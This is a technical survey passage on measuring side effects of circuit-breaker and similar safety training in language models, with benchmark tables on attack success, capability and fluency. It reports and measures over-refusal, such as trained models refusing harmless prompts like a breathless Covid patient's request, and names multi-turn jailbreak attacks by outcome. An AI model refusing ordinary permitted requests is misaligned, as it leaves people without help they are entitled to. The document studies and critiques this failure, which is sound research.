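The constrained methods would need some changes to work with an L2 anchor. PDU allows the retain loss to rise by a set percentage of its starting value, but an L2 anchor, like a KL term, starts at zero, so the limit would also be zero. The trainer could instead run a few fixed-weight trials and set the limit at the drift where benign tests begin to fail. Another option is to keep the safety loss on hidden states but cap cross-entropy, which starts above zero and is closer to what users see.

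GRU has a similar problem with a squared anchor, whose gradient is zero before the first update, leaving nothing to project out. After that, projection can stop drift from growing but doesn't reduce drift that has already happened, so the objective still needs an ordinary retain term.

BLADE's ablations also suggest that a cap works best with a safety loss whose gradient falls to zero once the loss reaches its target. The RR and RMU losses meet this condition, but RepBend's would probably need a margin.

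## Measuring what the trained model has lost

Different tests can give very different estimates of how much damage training has done to the same model. Tests of knowledge usually show little damage after representation-control training, while harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and long open-ended answers often show much more.

### The 2024 circuit-breaker results

Zou and colleagues reported the following results for Llama-3-8B. The Open LLM average covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the attack success rate (ASR) is an average over direct requests and nine attacks.

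| Measure | Original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM average (%) | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Average ASR (%) | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Refusals on WildChat (%) | 2.2 | 6.2 |

On these figures, attacks succeeded a tenth as often and the model lost almost no capability. Later evaluations showed that the figures overstated its robustness, and the loss of capability also looks larger on other tests.

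Of the six tests in the Open LLM average, HellaSwag fell the most. Accuracy went from 78.6% to 76.8% on Llama-3 and from 84.8% to 82.6% on Mistral-7B, although Mistral's average didn't change. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so drops of this size are well outside sampling noise. Evaluators usually score it by the probability the model gives to the text of each of four possible endings. This is closer to writing than picking a letter is, so the drop might be an early sign of lost fluency.

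Within days of the release, outside researchers tested the public Llama-3 model on a subset of OR-Bench, a large synthetic collection of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. The researchers also repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and ran Claude 3 Opus on both sets.

| Refusals (%) | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 9 | 38.5 |
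| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |

WildChat and OR-Bench rank the last two models in opposite orders. Many of the WildChat "refusals" had nothing to do with danger. Claude declined to write fan fiction about copyrighted characters, for example, or asked for clarification. On OR-Bench, the model with circuit breakers seemed to react to particular words. It refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law".

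The WildChat refusal rate estimates how often an ordinary user gets a refusal. If 2% of an assistant's requests resemble OR-Bench prompts, a rise in the refusal rate on those prompts from 4% to 38.5% adds only 0.7 points to the overall rate. The OR-Bench rate is still useful because such requests may be a large part of the work of a nurse, a security engineer or a crime novelist.

### Over-refusal with ability intact

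Lu, Liu and colleagues report the clearest case of a model whose ability was unchanged but whose usability was badly damaged. They compared ordinary circuit breakers with X-Boundary on Qwen2.5-14B and trained both versions on multi-turn harmful data. Crescendo is an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, and HumanEval is a coding test. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
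|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack ASR | 71.5 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| RedQueen ASR | 63.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Crescendo ASR | 36.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| MMLU | 80.1 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| HumanEval | 79.9 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| XSTest over-refusal | 4.0 | 43.6 | 5.2 |
| OKTest over-refusal | 10.0 | 51.3 | 13.7 |
| OR-Bench over-refusal | 1.3 | 32.0 | 4.0 |
| PHTest over-refusal | 4.0 | 64.3 | 8.3 |

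MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval scores alone give no reason to prefer X-Boundary. The XSTest and OKTest figures for circuit breakers are identical to those for ordinary refusal training in the same comparison, which may be a copying error. But OR-Bench and PHTest have separate figures for each method and show the same pattern.

Gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B raised refusals on PHTest from 5.6% to 85.3%, while MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 74.3% to 74.6%. Lu, Liu and colleagues warn that attack success rate (ASR) is unreliable for such a model, because the model resists attacks partly by refusing almost everything.

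The same gap appears with defences other than representation control. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) made small models refuse one category of harm at a time by editing only the weights most involved in refusal. On Llama-3.2-1B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to between 3.4% and 11.4%, depending on the category, while MMLU accuracy increased every time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens of an answer in parallel. With two of the defences, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but refusals on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

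Refusal rates on dangerous prompts are equally uninformative by themselves. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested frontier models on prompts from biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, according to the *RefusalBench* website. The benchmark's main metric is Youden's J, the refusal rate on prompts that a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on benign prompts.

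Lu, Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on HarmBench's harmful requests without any attack. The original model complied with 15.8%, the circuit-breaker model with 4.6% and X-Boundary with 2.9%. Subtracting each model's refusal rate on PHTest from its non-compliance rate on HarmBench gives a J of 80 for the original, 31 for circuit breakers and 89 for X-Boundary. By this measure, circuit breakers made the model much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But J weights both kinds of error equally, which may not match a developer's priorities, and its value depends on how hard the two prompt sets are.

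### Reasoning models

Circuit breakers had little effect on the distilled reasoning models in the same study. On DeepSeek-R1 Llama-8B, they reduced HarmBench ASR from 55.4% to 52.8% and ActorAttack's success rate from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced them to 13.3% and 34.0%. Lu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of reasoning models differ from those of ordinary ones, though the run may also have been too short.

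The ineffective circuit-breaker model refused only 1.6% to 8.0% of harmless prompts on the four tests. This doesn't count in its favour, because training that barely changes a model's response to harmful text will usually do little damage elsewhere. The damage from two methods is worth comparing only when both have made the model safer by a similar amount.

The next table gives the average number of tokens the models wrote per problem. LiveCode is a set of programming problems.

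| Model and test | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, AIME | 15,672 | 15,488 | 13,311 |
| Llama-8B, GPQA | 8,911 | 9,089 | 8,233 |
| Llama-8B, LiveCode | 6,457 | 6,480 | 6,498 |
| Qwen-7B, AIME | 11,047 | 12,610 | 12,960 |
| Qwen-7B, GPQA | 8,593 | 8,356 | 8,238 |
| Qwen-7B, LiveCode | 6,683 | 6,537 | 6,583 |

Lu, Liu and colleagues conclude that X-Boundary shortens the output and might indirectly affect reasoning. The Llama model's AIME solutions did become 15% shorter, but the Qwen model's became 17% longer. Neither model's AIME accuracy fell.

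Neither change proves that training did harm. A shorter solution may leave out useful checks or useless repetition, and a longer one may be more careful or just repeat itself. Running the test at several token limits helps distinguish these cases. If the trained model needs 12,000 tokens to reach the accuracy that the original reached with 8,000, it is less efficient even if their final scores are equal. The median length is also worth reporting, since a few solutions that run to the limit can shift the mean on a test as small as AIME.

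### How much is due to data and tuning

Yousefpour and colleagues tested the public circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B and trained their own, so their comparison shows how much results can vary within one method. In the table, higher XSTest and WildJailbreak scores are better.

| Llama-3-8B | Average ASR (%) | XSTest (%) | Benign WildJailbreak (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
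| Original | 34.0 | 85.1 | 92.0 | 7.84 | 65.9 | 74.5 |
| Circuit breakers, public | 8.0 | 85.8 | 52.4 | 7.71 | 65.8 | 74.5 |
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 8.6 | 84.4 | 89.2 | 7.74 | 65.7 | 76.0 |
| RepBend | 3.1 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 7.71 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| RMU | 10.8 | 76.9 | 72.4 | 4.01 | 58.2 | 73.5 |

The two circuit-breaker models differ by 37 points on benign WildJailbreak prompts but score almost the same on the ability tests. They share a method and a starting model, so the gap must come from the data or the training settings, more likely the data. The retrained model was trained on UltraChat, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which include harmless prompts worded like attacks. The public model's retain set included XSTest instead. Each model did better on the test that most resembled its own training data, by a small margin in one case and a large one in the other.

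The retrained and public models had the same average ASR, but the retrained model's was lower when attackers could only send prompts (2.9% against 6.6%) and higher when they had access to the model's internals (18.0% against 10.2%). On Mistral-7B, the retrained version answered more of the benign prompts (97.6% against 82.0%) but was easier to attack on average (19.2% against 11.7%), so part of that gain was a trade-off against robustness.

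RMU's MT-Bench score of 4.01 reflects one configuration more than the method itself. Yousefpour and colleagues ran RMU with a retain weight of 3, far below the original 1,200, though differences in averaging may explain part of the gap between the two weights. Their paper describes no hyperparameter search for RMU comparable to the one for RepBend.

RepBend's results also vary between models. When Yousefpour and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B with the same loss weights and layers, tuning only the learning rate and the number of steps, the share of benign WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 82.8%, while its MT-Bench and MMLU scores rose slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same loss weights lowered the share of benign prompts answered by only 0.4 points.

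Evaluation settings can produce gaps of this size too. RepBend scored 73.0% on GSM8K in its own paper, but Simko and colleagues measured 49.1% for the public version. The scores in the RepBend paper are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions and a standard error of about three points. Sampling error therefore can't explain the difference. The prompt format might explain it, or the public weights might differ from those tested in the paper.

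For X-Boundary on Qwen2.5-14B, no ablation separates the effects of the boundary-safe data, the separation loss and the shorter run. Better data alone would probably have narrowed the gap for ordinary circuit breakers, as it did on the smaller models.

A fair comparison would use the same data and tuning effort for both methods and match them on either over-refusal or ASR. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they compared circuit breakers with harmfulness probes, small classifiers that read the hidden states and stop the answer when it looks harmful. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged about as many WildChat requests as the circuit-breaker model refused. On Llama-3, all three defences then had an over-refusal rate of 6.2%, and the average ASR over five settings was 9.0% for a linear probe, 6.8% for a small neural network and 3.1% for circuit breakers. Equal rates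 on WildChat don't guarantee equal rates on OR-Bench, so developers should match the rates on the kind of prompt that matters most to them.

A single combined score is a poor substitute for such a match. Yousefpour and colleagues average safety, over-refusal and ability into one score, and benign WildJailbreak prompts count for one sixth of it. The 37-point gap between the two circuit-breaker models shrinks to less than six points in that average.

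### Fluency

Gibberish is the intended result of circuit-breaker training when an attack forces the model to start a harmful answer, but it is a sign of damage when the request is harmless. Evaluations should therefore label each output as an answer, a refusal or nonsense, and report results for harmful and harmless prompts separately. RepBend's Llama-3 model produced garbled text on only 3 of 320 HarmBench requests, so it mostly gave readable refusals.

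Automatic refusal counts often have no separate label for nonsense. The demonstration data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page, for example, use a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals. Nonsense contains none of these phrases, so it counts as a success on a harmless prompt. Zou and colleagues counted nonsense caught by their perplexity check as refusals, so their 6.2% may include both actual refusals and nonsense.

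MMLU is worth scoring in two ways, because a multiple-choice test can miss that a model now writes nonsense. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model never writes anything. In *TERM* (2026), the model writes an answer and the evaluator extracts the chosen option. If only the written score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but refuses, ignores the format or can't produce a usable answer. Such a failure can push accuracy far below chance, as when training on refusals alone reduced it to 9.3%.

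A model can keep its score on one generation benchmark and lose much of it on another. Llama-3 trained with RMU stayed within a point of its original GSM8K score, but its MT-Bench score nearly halved. Task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes learned from safe text and subtracts those learned from harmful text, had the opposite effect. Llama-3's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 3.0%, while its MMLU accuracy stayed at 66% and its MT-Bench score fell only to 7.00.

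Several measurements on long, freely written answers can find a loss of fluency:

- **Perplexity in short windows.** The frozen reference model can score the trained model's answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a 500-token answer has an average loss of 1 for the first 450 tokens and 8 for the last 50, where it turns into nonsense. The overall perplexity is 5.5, compared with 2.7 for a fluent answer, and it may pass unnoticed. The perplexity of the last 50 tokens alone is about 3,000.
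- **Repetition.** Language models quickly learn to expect a repeated fragment, so endless repetition can have low perplexity. Some of RepBend's garbled answers were of this kind. The share of distinct four-token sequences catches it. In a 200-token answer that repeats two tokens, only 2 of the 197 sequences are distinct.
- **Comparison with the original model.** A judge sees the two models' answers to the same harmless prompt, in random order, and picks the better one. This can find vague or evasive answers that are grammatical. Someone should also read a few dozen of the pairs.
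- **Length and stopping.** A rise in the share of answers that hit the token limit, or that end mid-sentence, is a warning sign.
- **Hidden-state norms.** Zou and colleagues found that norms often rise sharply when the circuit breakers take effect. Logging them on harmless text could show where the safety training interferes, even if the answer recovers.

Test answers need to be long because the chance of a breakdown grows with length. If each token has a one in ten thousand chance of starting a breakdown, independently of the others, then about 1% of 100-token answers will break down, 10% of 1,000-token answers and 78% of 15,000-token reasoning traces. The over-refusal test in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* stops each answer after 128 tokens, which is enough to detect most refusals but cannot detect breakdowns that start later.

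A model with a low retain loss may still have become worse at generating text. Trainers compute the loss on existing text, where every earlier token is correct. When the model generates its own text, each mistake becomes part of what it has to continue.

### Newer models, agents and long conversations

Recent work shows that safety training doesn't have to increase over-refusal. *HARC* starts from the finding that a model represents "this is harmful" and "refuse" as two separate directions in its hidden states, and that jailbreaks work by suppressing one or both. Its training makes the two directions active together on harmful text and penalises both on harmless prompts. Of the four losses, a KL term on harmless answers has the largest weight, because the researchers consider the model's ability the easiest thing to damage. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the average attack success rate fell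 by more than three quarters, and the models refused fewer harmless prompts than before training.

These models were two years old in 2026, and most published measurements of representation-control training used models of similar age and size. Little is known about how the training's side effects differ in current frontier models.

The evidence on agents is also limited. Circuit breakers preserved Llama-3's score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, but that score measures whether function calls are correct, and an agent often needs many correct steps in a row. If training makes each step fail an extra 1% of the time, a 20-step task loses about 18% of its successful runs. Whole tasks therefore need to be tested too, but the results are noisy. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) found that many web tasks succeed in one run and fail in an identical rerun.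 At the rates measured there, comparing single runs can't detect differences smaller than about four percentage points. Running the original model several times shows how large a drop must be to exceed this variation.

The evaluations have a similar gap for long conversations. Lu, Liu and colleagues measured attacks over many turns, but their ability and over-refusal tests used single prompts. MT-Bench has only two turns. A model trained on multi-turn harmful dialogues might refuse harmless ones that begin the same way. For example, a history student might ask the same innocent opening questions that ActorAttack uses. Evaluators could write harmless conversations with these openings, let each model answer every turn, and record the first turn at which it refuses or writes nonsense.

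### A minimum set of tests

Both the original and the trained model should take every test with the same prompts, decoding settings and judge. A reasonable minimum is:

1. **Harmful requests,** with and without attacks, including several multi-turn attacks. Label nonsense separately from refusals.
2. **Knowledge,** using MMLU scored both by likelihood and from written answers.
3. **Mathematics and code,** using GSM8K's 1,319 problems and a coding test. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the three-point rise with circuit breakers on Qwen2.5-14B amounts to five problems. Add a test for every specialist skill that the model must keep.
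4. **Boundary-safe prompts** from at least two sources, one of them handwritten and neither of them in the retain set. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, OKTest has 300 and the hard version of OR-Bench has 1,319.
5. **Ordinary requests,** about 500 from real conversations, to estimate how often users will meet a refusal.
6. **Long writing** on harmless prompts, with the fluency measurements above and answers of at least 1,000 tokens.
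7. **The intended use,** such as long reasoning with its length recorded, harmless conversations of ten or more turns, or complete agent tasks with at least three runs each.

Results from different papers are rarely comparable, even when the tests share a name. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and counts indirect refusals, in which the model avoids the question without declining. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* uses 250 and counts only full refusals. Yousefpour and colleagues use all 450 XSTest prompts, of which 200 are unsafe by design, so their score isn't an over-refusal rate.

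Both models receive the same prompts, so the most informative count is how many responses changed. Suppose that on 250 safe prompts, 13 answers become refusals and 3 refusals become answers. The net increase is 10 refusals, or 4 percentage points, with a standard error of √(13 + 3)/250, or 1.6 points. Treating the two sets of responses as unrelated samples with refusal rates of 4% and 8% would give a standard error of 2.1 points, which might make a real increase look like noise.

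Results also vary between training runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues repeated their experiments three times on Mistral-7B, and the standard deviations of the three over-refusal rates were all below one point. This variation is small compared with the differences reported in this section, but a new method or model may be less stable.

### From symptom to remedy

The table lists common failures. Ablations support the rows on boundary-safe prompts, missing refusals and long reasoning. The other rows are based on single comparisons or on how the losses work, so fixing those failures should start with changing one thing at a time and doing a short rerun.

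| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ability is unchanged, but the model refuses many boundary-safe prompts | The retain set lacks such prompts, or training ran too long | Add boundary-safe prompts, then a separation loss; try earlier checkpoints; rerun attacks with an innocent pretext |
| Over-refusal improves on one test only | The retain set and the test share a source | Add prompts from other sources and test on new ones |
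| The model writes nonsense on short harmless prompts | The retain loss is too weak, or the safety loss has no stopping point | Check the averaging and padding mask, recalibrate the retain weight, add a margin to the safety loss |
| Harmless answers start well but break down later | The retain set has only short texts | Add long answers or reasoning traces and test at full length |
| MMLU is stable, but mathematics, code or another skill collapses | The retain set doesn't cover that skill or format | Add examples of it, with complete worked answers |
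| MMLU falls only when the model has to write the answer | Refusals, lost formatting or lost fluency | Read the failed answers, then treat whichever fault is most common |
| Plain harmful requests produce nonsense instead of a refusal | The retain set has no refusals | Add refusals and check that ASR stays acceptable |
| ASR and benign behaviour both stay almost the same | Too little training, too large a retain weight, or harmful examples unlike the model's own style | Check that the safety loss falls, train longer, lower the retain weight, or rewrite the harmful examples |
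| Reasoning accuracy holds, but solutions become much longer or shorter | The hidden states on reasoning text have drifted | Compare accuracy at several token limits and add reasoning traces if it has fallen |
| An agent's results change from run to run | Noise in the test | Repeat both models' runs before changing the training |
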